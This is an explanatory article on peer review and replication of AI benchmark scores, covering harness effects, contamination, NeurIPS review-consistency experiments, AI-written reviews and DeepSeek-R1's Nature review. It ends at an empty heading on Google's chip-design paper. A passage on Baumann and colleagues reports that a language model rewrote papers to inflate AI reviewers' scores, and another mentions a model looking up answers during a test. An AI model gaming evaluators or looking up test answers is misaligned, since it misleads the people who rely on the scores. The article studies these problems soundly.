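# Peer review and independent replication of AI benchmark results

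## Benchmark scores and the ways of checking them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that supported a levelling rod and gave a reference height. AI companies now publish benchmark scores with most new models. Buyers and investors read the scores, researchers cite them, and under the European Union's AI Act they are one factor in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

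Most of these scores come from the company that built the model. They have had no outside review, meaning an examination of the methods by people who do not work for the organisation that produced the score. How far a reader can rely on such a score depends on what could have gone wrong in producing it and whether anyone could have noticed. In a hypothetical example, a company announces that its new model scored 80% on a coding test of 500 tasks.

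### From tasks to a percentage

In each of the 500 tasks, the model receives a faulty program and a written description of the fault. Automatic tests then check whether the model's repair works.

The prompt, the text that gives the model its task, has no standard wording even for simple benchmarks. Epoch AI, an organisation that evaluates AI models it did not build, compared four public software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each package used a different prompt, and their default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on so few questions.

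To complete a coding task, a model has to open files, run commands and test its fix. It does this through a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which it receives tasks and returns answers. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, changing only the harness changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%.

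The harness runs each task in an isolated computing environment, which sometimes fails. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Omitting that many tasks would matter in the invented case, since 382 solved tasks are 80% of 477 but only 76% of 500.

The company also decides how many attempts the model gets at each task. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of solving each task in one attempt. If the company allows two independent attempts and counts a task as solved when either works, the expected score is 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. Both figures are accurate, provided the announcement gives the number of attempts.

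The next step is scoring. For code, the harness runs the automatic tests. For multiple-choice questions, a short program searches the reply for a letter. A second AI model often grades free-text answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can change the result considerably.

The last step is to average the results, so a model that solves 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. A rival model that scores 78% may therefore be no worse. Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but not the uncertainty from the small number of questions.

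Outsiders who want to repeat the test may also struggle to get the same model in working order. They usually reach it through a company that hosts it. When Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosts, every model's score varied with the host, and some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on another benchmark, tau-bench, between its own interface and a widely used standard one. An outside team can therefore get a low score because of the host or interface it used, even if the developer did not exaggerate its own result.

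### Peer review, reproduction, replication and audit

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Reviewers read the paper but do not normally rerun the experiment. Some computing conferences have added that as a separate step. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the database conference SIGMOD has had a reproducibility review since 2008, and special committees at ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, evaluate the code and data behind papers.

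In a reproduction, another team obtains the result using the original materials and settings. For the coding test, these are the same 500 tasks, prompt, harness and number of attempts. In a replication, another team tests the same claim with its own implementation or with newly written questions. In an audit, auditors inspect records, data or tasks to find out whether the company produced the score as stated and whether the test works.

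Other writers use some of these words differently. Barba (2018) surveyed publications across many fields and found that groups used "reproduce" and "replicate" in contradictory senses. Until 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) put a "Results Replicated" badge on a paper when another team had obtained the result with the authors' own code and data, and a "Results Reproduced" badge when the other team had built everything itself. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) used the words the other way round. It defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that have each gathered their own data.

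The ACM then swapped its two definitions, as it explained in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). It left the old badges as they were, so a "replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 means what "reproduced" means now. The ACM and the National Academies now agree about reproduction. A smaller difference remains over replication, for which the ACM asks for independently built materials and the National Academies ask for new data. For benchmarks, independently built materials mean a new harness, and new data means new questions. "Replication" covers both below, but whether a replication can detect contamination depends on which kind it is.

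A repeat run does not conclusively verify a benchmark score. The National Academies point out that rerunning code with an undetected error will give the same wrong answer. They add that neither a successful replication nor a single failed one settles whether the original result was right. In a number of systematic efforts across several fields, more than half of the attempts to reproduce computational results failed, mainly because the original researchers had given too little detail about their data, code and procedure.

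### Five ways for the 80% to be wrong

| Fault | Peer review | Reproduction | Replication | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Only if the paper contradicts itself | Yes, if the slip is large | Shows a gap but not its cause | Yes |
| Favourable settings | Only if the paper discloses them | No | Yes, with a different harness | Yes, given records of every run |
| Contamination | Rarely | No | Only with new questions | Yes, given the training data |
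| Faulty answer key | Rarely | No | Sometimes, with new questions | Yes |
| Test measures the wrong thing | Yes, if reviewers press the point | No | Rarely | Partly |

Suppose a model solved 350 of 500 tasks, a score of 70%, but someone typed 80% by mistake. A second team that runs the test with the same settings will get a score near 70% and discover the error. If the true score were 79%, a rerun would probably miss the error, because two runs of the same model can easily differ by a percentage point. An auditor with the log of the original run could catch either error by counting the solved tasks.

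Favourable settings are harder to detect. Suppose the company tried eight harnesses, got scores between 68% and 80%, and announced only the best one. This is selective reporting, which means publishing the favourable results of several tests and withholding the rest. If a second team reproduces the test with the announced settings, it will get 80% again, which makes the score look more reliable than it is. If the team replicates the test with its own harness, it might get 72%. The company could reply, with some justification, that its harness better shows what the model can do. Epoch AI holds that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that measuring the most a model can do requires the leading commercial products. An eight-point gap is therefore a reason to ask for the company's records, since only they can show how many harnesses it tried.

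Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Publishing test sets openly makes it more likely. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet for everyone, although statistics prescribed locking them away. If the 500 tasks and their repairs were in the invented model's training data, the model can score 80% partly from memory, and it will do so again for any team that uses the same tasks, whatever harness that team builds. Newly written tasks can expose the problem. If the score falls to 60% on them, the cause may be memory, or the new tasks may be harder, so the second team also needs to show that other models or human programmers find the two sets equally difficult. An audit of the training data would be more direct, but it requires the company's permission. It also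 wouldn't reveal whether a model with web access looked up the answers during the test, so the team would need to check the record of what the model did.

Suppose the answer key is faulty, and on 30 tasks the automatic tests reject repairs that work. The model then solved 430 of the 500 tasks, so its score should be 86% instead of the reported 80%. Tests that accept bad repairs would make the score too high. Everyone who uses the same key gets the same wrong total, and a peer reviewer is unlikely to read 500 tasks. Finding the errors takes an audit, in which someone checks the tasks one by one.

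The last fault concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Perhaps all 500 tasks are short repairs to small programs, and the company presents the score as evidence that its model can do a software engineer's job. The arithmetic and answer key are correct and the model never saw the tasks before the test, but the score doesn't support the claim. Every rerun gives 80%, and so will a fresh set of 500 short repairs, so finding this fault requires someone to think about what software engineers do. Peer reviewers can do this well if the claim appears in a paper and they choose to question it. An auditor can do part of it by comparing the tasks with the company's description of them.

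### How peer review became routine

Peer review has more prestige than the other checks, and it is younger than modern science, although many people assume otherwise. *In referees we trust?* (2017), an article by the historian Melinda Baldwin, gives William Whewell a better claim to having started it than Henry Oldenburg. Whewell proposed in 1831 that the Royal Society commission reports on papers and print them. He and the other first referee disagreed so strongly that they had trouble drafting a report both would sign, and the Society soon kept its reports confidential. Oldenburg, who founded the Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, chose its contents himself. The story that he consulted experts on submitted papers is mostly incorrect, according to Baldwin's encyclopedia entry *Peer Review* (2020), which traces it to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert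 Merton.

Gingras (2017), in *Peer review as conflict*, objects to calling Whewell the inventor of peer review. Gingras cites the Royal Society's council minutes of March 1665 and distinguishes establishing the idea of peer review from applying it regularly. Baldwin agrees that the Society's members were nominally required to review the journal's contents, so part of the disagreement is about whether a rule counts as peer review when the editor mostly ignores it.

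The record is clearer for the later period. Refereeing remained optional until the Second World War, and journals without it lost no standing. The French Académie des Sciences decided in 1835 not to referee its *Comptes rendus* because it wanted to publish quickly. *Nature* left decisions to its editors well into the twentieth century. In 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from *Physical Review*, offended that the editor had shown it to an anonymous expert before printing it. *Physical Review* did not officially require all papers to be refereed until the 1960s. *Science* began sending papers to outside experts in the 1950s, when its editorial board could no longer keep up with the work.

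Editors wanted help because of their workload, but Baldwin attributes scientists' view of refereeing as a mark of sound science to public funding. US government spending on research had grown about 25-fold by 1953, and in the 1970s members of Congress attacked particular National Science Foundation grants as frivolous. At hearings in July 1975, witness after witness defended review by fellow scientists as indispensable. Baldwin's book *In Referees We Trust?* (2026) argues that this defence succeeded so well that an optional procedure became the expected guarantee of quality for all of science. Refereeing provides a more modest assurance. Baldwin quotes the biologist Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher PLOS, as saying that when a paper has passed, it means "a few (1–4) people read it over and didn't see any major problems".

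### From reviewed papers to press releases

AI companies now often publish their results without even that much scrutiny. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) assume, without measuring it, that the main way of comparing models has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs. They read the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and recorded every benchmark named. They left out research papers and model cards (the technical documents that accompany a model).

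Speed is one plausible reason for the move. Baack and colleagues put the time from submission to publication at five to six months for the main AI conferences. The 11 developers averaged about one release a month each, counting variants such as "Pro" and "Flash" separately, so a developer that waited for peer review could have replaced the model before the paper came out.

Of the 139 announcements, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they named 231. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%. Two models may therefore have few benchmarks in common. This variety also makes more work for anyone who wants to reproduce the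 scores, since many of these benchmarks need their own prompts, environment and scoring.

A growing share of benchmark authors work in industry. Company researchers made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors and academics 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. A benchmark's authors may belong to a different company from the one that reports a score on it, so these figures do not show that companies are testing their models on their own benchmarks.

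The announcements give more cause for concern about construct validity. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and the developer xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues also class GPQA Diamond as a test of general knowledge, although 90% of its questions are on chemistry and physics and the rest are on biology. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories and the other two reviewed the choices, but no one independently coded them a second time, so figures that depend on those categories are less reliable than the counts of who used which benchmark.

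## What peer review of benchmark papers checks and misses

Company announcements rarely go through peer review, but some of the benchmarks in them have done so. SWE-bench, the collection of coding tasks from which OpenAI took the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, appeared at ICLR in 2024. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML are the three leading machine-learning conferences, and researchers in the field much prefer them to journals. A conference's reviewers judge the benchmark and the scores that its authors obtained with the models of the time, but they don't review the scores that companies later report on it.

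### How NeurIPS reviews a benchmark

NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Before then, researchers submitted benchmarks to the main track, alongside papers on new methods. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the track's founders complained that the conference gave researchers too little incentive to publish on data and benchmarks, and thought the main track's criteria might not suit such work. NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets track for 2026. It still takes new benchmarks, and its chairs now also invite critiques, reproductions and audits of existing ones.

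The NeurIPS 2026 call for papers makes double-blind review the default, so authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Reviewers must be able to open the data without asking the authors for it. Submissions with new datasets also include a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format, with fields for known biases and intended uses. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, warned in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that they would flag submissions without those fields.

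The rules on code are looser. According to the NeurIPS call for papers, authors must release code if their main contribution is something other people will run, such as a benchmark suite. But in its instructions to reviewers of benchmark papers, NeurIPS only strongly encourages code and lets authors leave it out if they give a convincing reason.

The reviewers are other researchers, who work unpaid, and many have to review because they submitted a paper themselves. An area chair reads the reviews of each paper and recommends a decision to more senior chairs. In 2026 the main review period lasted four weeks, from May 29 to June 25, and the authors had six days in July to reply.

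NeurIPS asks reviewers of a benchmark paper to assess the task design, choice of questions and evaluation setup. They also consider whether the benchmark fills a real gap and whether the paper deals with saturation, when models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Under clarity, they assess whether another team could re-run the benchmark from the paper.

NeurIPS does not require reviewers to run anything, so they can review a benchmark paper just by reading it. It advises those who do run submitted code to use an isolated environment, since nobody has checked the code for security problems. Reviewers also do not have to read the supplementary material, where authors often put prompts and settings. They get an automatic report on whether the dataset's links work and whether its description is complete, but they will find a wrong answer in the key only if they happen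 to check that question.

Cost is one reason not to expect reviewers to rerun a benchmark. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and a complete run of a benchmark like it costs thousands of dollars per model, according to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). An unpaid reviewer with several papers to read in four weeks is unlikely to spend that.

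### Two committees, one paper

Acceptance also depends on who reviews the paper, and NeurIPS has run two experiments to measure how much. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, split the reviewers at random into two groups and had both judge the same 170 papers, about a tenth of the submissions, though four of the 170 dropped out. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalyses the results. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger repeat by the chairs' successors, in which the committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

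| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 43 of 87 (49.4%) | 203 of 401 (50.6%) |
| Rejections that the other committee contradicted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees each accepted a share *p* of the papers by lottery, they would disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them. At 2021's average acceptance rate of 22.7%, that is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, which is closer to the lottery's rate than to perfect agreement.

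The two committees agreed mostly about which papers to reject. Of the 882 papers in 2021, both committees rejected 580 and both accepted 99. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 50% chance of being rejected by the other. If acceptance had been random, that chance would have been 77%, so acceptance carries some information about a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference reran its reviewing.

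NeurIPS also selects some accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight", and these choices are no more reliable. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other chose 25, with only three in common. More than half of the papers that either committee picked for a spotlight were rejected by the other.

Many of the split decisions involved papers near the borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about the split decisions and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. These cases matter most to someone who relies on a published benchmark, but Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how many there were.

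To find out why reviewers disagreed, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each of about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014 as the sum of the quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. With leniency removed, the variance was 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, so personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation.

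Cortes and Lawrence then checked how often other researchers had cited the papers after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores and citations had practically no correlation (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were correlated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. But the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which by itself would weaken any correlation, and a much-cited paper can be wrong.

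Agreement between reviewers wouldn't prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so agree perfectly for a bad reason. The papers in these experiments came from the main conference, so reviewers of benchmark papers may agree more or less often.

### What gets through

Another way to judge peer review is to inspect the papers that passed it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) did this for 445 benchmark papers, focusing mainly on construct validity. The team started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language technology conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out most of those. A group of 29 experts then made the final selection and answered a set of questions about each paper.

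Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, readers cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Reviewers could have spotted the omission without running any code.

Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to measure. They counted even an author's suggestion that a design better captured users' intentions as evidence. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".

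Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from easily available data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, the mathematics competition behind the most popular benchmark in the 2025 company announcements. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems have numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

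These percentages depend on judgement. Two experts independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Questions about definitions and validity leave more room for opinion than the question of whether a paper contains a statistical test. Bean and colleagues also had no comparison group of rejected or unreviewed benchmarks. Their results show that papers with these weaknesses pass peer review, but review may still have removed worse papers or improved the ones it accepted.

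In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices, covering a benchmark's life from design to retirement. Most of the 24 did not report statistical significance, and their results were hard to replicate.

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi asked the narrower question of whether a reader could tell from a paper and its public code what its authors had run. They had found two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, and after an afternoon of reading they couldn't tell which to cite. They examined twelve well-known papers, of which eight introduced benchmarks for agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) and four introduced older benchmarks with fixed questions. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five categories.

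| What the paper discloses | Agent benchmarks (8) | Older benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and grader of the benchmark | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the test or identified the exact software environment. Several named a version label, but a label can later point to different software, so a second team might follow the instructions and still run something else. AgentBench had the best score of the eight, 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, had the worst, 0.20.

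The gap between the two groups is less certain than the averages suggest. A single auditor scored all the papers, two of them from only an abstract and the notes that accompany the code. The auditor also seems to have applied the cost category unevenly. MBPP, an older coding benchmark, got full marks because it reports the computing used for training. SWE-bench also reports training time but got zero because it gives no cost for the test itself. By that stricter standard, MBPP would also get zero, and the older papers' average would fall from 0.66 to 0.59.

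Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness category, which applies only to agent papers, lowers the agent average. Their figures contradict this, since the average without it would be 0.36. The comparison also doesn't test peer review, because SWE-bench, WebArena and AgentBench were all reviewed at ICLR, while the paper that introduced GSM8K, one of the four older benchmarks, circulated as a preprint.

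The auditor found omissions but no false statements, although an audit of disclosure would have missed most false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that evaluation software should automatically record the settings of every run. They expect less from stricter peer review, because reviewers cannot check what a paper leaves out. Reviewers can still easily see that a paper gives no cost or number of attempts, and ask for them.

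### More papers and AI-written reviews

Reviewers would have to do this extra work while submissions are rising fast. NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 for its 2026 meeting, about double the previous year's number. The conference recruited over 28,000 reviewers and chairs, nearly three times as many as the year before, and growth at that pace brings in less experienced people.

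AI writes at least part of some papers. NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector on the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, and 273 of them (28.2%) got the highest possible score. That score indicates substantial use of AI in many parts of a paper, but does not mean that AI wrote all of it.

Reviewers also use AI. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied the 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had classed as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI. ICML let one group of reviewers use it for limited purposes, while another group had agreed not to use it at all. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers linked to those papers had broken the rules they had accepted.

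In a trial for its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. The AI reviews included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. The system examined each paper in five stages, which covered its evaluations and correctness among other things, then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

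Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, and higher on five of the other eight criteria. Respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered, 49.4% thought the AI review had missed something that a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

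Participation was voluntary. Authors supplied about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews, while reviewers and chairs supplied most of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors have reason to resent human reviewers who criticised their papers, and the preference for AI reviews was indeed weaker among reviewers and chairs.

A study with stricter judges also partly favoured AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure that combines the three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human.

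Kim and colleagues told the models to make at most five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers made almost nine on average, so the models may have gained by leaving out their weaker points. The papers were also from the physical, biological and health sciences. The scientists listed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including a poor grasp of the conventions of particular subfields. But newer models have since replaced all three and may review better.

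A more lasting problem may be that AI reviewers are more alike than human ones. In the same study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. Three AI reviews of a benchmark paper would therefore be less varied than three human ones, and the AI reviewers would be more likely to miss the same flaws.

Baumann and colleagues' first of two objections to AI-written reviews is that they are too similar across papers. Among the real ICLR reviews the effect was small, with an average similarity between reviews of different papers of 0.486 for AI reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The effect was much larger when they generated new AI reviews of 60 papers. One model asked some version of "how does the method handle" about more than a fifth of those papers.

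Baumann and colleagues also object that authors can manipulate AI reviewers. They gave a language model each paper and its AI review and had it rewrite the paper without any new research. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average. This objection has less force against AAAI's system, which gave no scores. Baumann and colleagues don't rule out AI assistance, but they want conferences to test each tool for its particular task before relying on it. Biswas and colleagues also present AI reviews as a complement to human ones, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much testing should come first.

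Like human reviewers, the AAAI system was also liable to miss errors in a benchmark's data. It could search the web for related work and run short pieces of code to check a calculation, but it received only the paper from each submission, so it would not have caught a faulty answer key in a separate data file. Agents that rerun whole experiments could check more, though that is a different job from reviewing.

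Conferences are still experimenting with peer review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for language-technology conferences, has a tool that checks reviewers' drafts for weak objections, such as a complaint that results are unsurprising (*Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*). NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers for the main track of its 2026 conference to work without AI, use it freely or use it with structured guidance. Its Evaluations & Datasets track did not take part and banned AI from reviewing. Researchers are also studying how useful and accurate AI-written reviews are at EMNLP 2026, a language-technology conference (University of Texas at Austin, *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026*, 2026). Neither the NeurIPS experiment nor the EMNLP study appears to have published results by early December 2026.

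### A track for refutations

Because reviewers will always miss some errors, Schaeffer and colleagues want the field to put more effort into correcting papers after publication. A journal can retract a paper or attach a correction, but the large machine-learning conferences have no editorial board with the power to do either, and no one can force authors to withdraw a paper once it has been accepted. Critics mostly turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks the criticism and the authors can ignore it.

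Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Critics would submit a paper about an earlier one, reviewers would judge it by special criteria, and the original authors could respond. The conference would link the two papers so that readers of the first could find the second. The track would cover failed reproductions as well as repeatable results that don't support their authors' conclusions. Critiques of benchmarks with poor construct validity would fit well there.

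Schaeffer and colleagues concede that their case relies partly on anecdotes. One is about Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, and one of its two authors said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. A reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that refutations have a harder time in review, because reviewers often don't care about the work being criticized and occasionally have ties to it. Critics could object that the existing tracks already accept important refutations. A 2021 paper that won an award at NeurIPS, for example, argued that many supposed advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were not real improvements. But that paper came after the field had spent years on doubtful results.

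A dedicated track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that reviewers reject papers that only nitpick and allow criticism of the research but not of the researchers. Without a trial, it is hard to know whether reviewers could enforce these rules, and the proposal allows for a pilot.

The refutations could be wrong too. In one case, critics of a method for protecting image classifiers against manipulated inputs found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. To address this risk, Schaeffer and colleagues propose stricter review and several rounds of exchange with the original authors, which would add to reviewers' workload. Given the results of the 2014 and 2021 experiments, a second committee might well reject a refutation that the first accepted.

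Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the position paper track at NeurIPS 2025. No conference appears to have opened a track under the proposed name, but NeurIPS has adopted parts of the idea. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 by inviting researchers to repeat published results, is an official track at NeurIPS 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the track welcomes failed reproductions as much as successful ones. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept a paper, and the track's committee then checks it only lightly.

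The Evaluations & Datasets track covers more of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted for benchmarks, since it accepts critical analyses as well as reproductions. NeurIPS has not announced that either track will link a critique to the paper it criticises or give the original authors a formal part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues had critiques of conference papers in mind, but NeurIPS invites audits of "prior evaluations" to the Evaluations & Datasets track without saying where those evaluations must have appeared, so a critic could submit an audit of a score published only in a company's announcement.

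## Company AI results in scientific journals

A few company results are published in scientific journals. Journal editors can send a paper back for several rounds of changes and attach a correction years later. If peer review can make a company's claims trustworthy, it should do so at journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Outsiders have looked closely at three *Nature* papers with authors from AI companies. One introduced a language model, one a method for designing chips and one a benchmark.

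### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model for mathematics, coding and other problems that take several steps. Its preprint, which no journal had reviewed, reported scores close to those of a rival OpenAI model, and US share prices fell sharply after the release. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on September 17, 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report reprinted by *Scientific American*.

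DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program scores correct attempts 1 and the rest 0. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's referees, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the model makes 15 attempts and all of them are wrong, it learns nothing. The method therefore needs a starting model that already guesses right some of the time, so R1's abilities depend partly on what its starting model, V3 Base, had learned.

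In response to the referees, DeepSeek's researchers cut back on language that made the model sound like a person and added detail about safety and the kinds of training data. *Nature*'s accompanying editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), adds that referees raised the possibility of contamination. DeepSeek described its efforts to keep test questions out of the training data and added results on benchmarks released after R1. This was a good way to answer the referees, although DeepSeek ran the new tests itself.

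The editorial urged other companies to submit their models too. It argued that without peer review, developers can choose benchmarks that make their models look good, while independent referees can ask for evidence. The added tests support this argument. But R1 is unusually easy to check without a journal, because anyone can download it and run a benchmark on it. People had downloaded it 10.9 million times by the time the paper came out.

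The supplement to the peer-reviewed DeepSeek-R1 paper reported for the first time that training R1 from V3 Base cost $294,000. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on V3 Base, so the $294,000 is roughly 5% of the combined cost. Referees can ask for these figures but can't confirm them without the company's accounts.

The referees also took up the more serious accusation that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could have saved it much of the work. Media reports in January 2025 had suggested that OpenAI researchers believed this. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3 Base had been trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other companies' AI.

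Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this reply was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, another of the referees, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't copied examples. He relied more on other laboratories' attempts to repeat DeepSeek's recipe, which suggested that it worked well enough without them. Those results make the accusation less plausible, but DeepSeek could still have copied examples it didn't need. An audit of the training data might settle the matter, but DeepSeek has not published the data.

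A later commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, a journal from *Nature*'s publisher, criticised this omission. According to *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post about the commentary, the main text of the R1 paper says in one sentence that the training data came from the internet. The 83-page supplement counts the mathematics problems and the amount of code, but doesn't say where they came from or how DeepSeek collected them. The post calls the safety evaluation thorough but objects that it used only fixed tests, whereas real attackers adapt. It also faults the paper for not discussing who is responsible when the model produces harmful text. The complaint about data matters most for the benchmark scores, because outsiders can't check whether the training data contained the test questions without access to it.

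Kambhampati credits DeepSeek for going through review, saying the company "basically showed its hand." But Kambhampati doubts that a fixed set of problems can show whether a model reasons or remembers, and thinks researchers have read too much into the "thinking" text that R1 writes before an answer. Training rewarded R1 for its final answer, so any detours on the way to a correct answer were rewarded too. Kambhampati had this doubt while refereeing the paper and still had it after publication.

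### Google's chip-design paper

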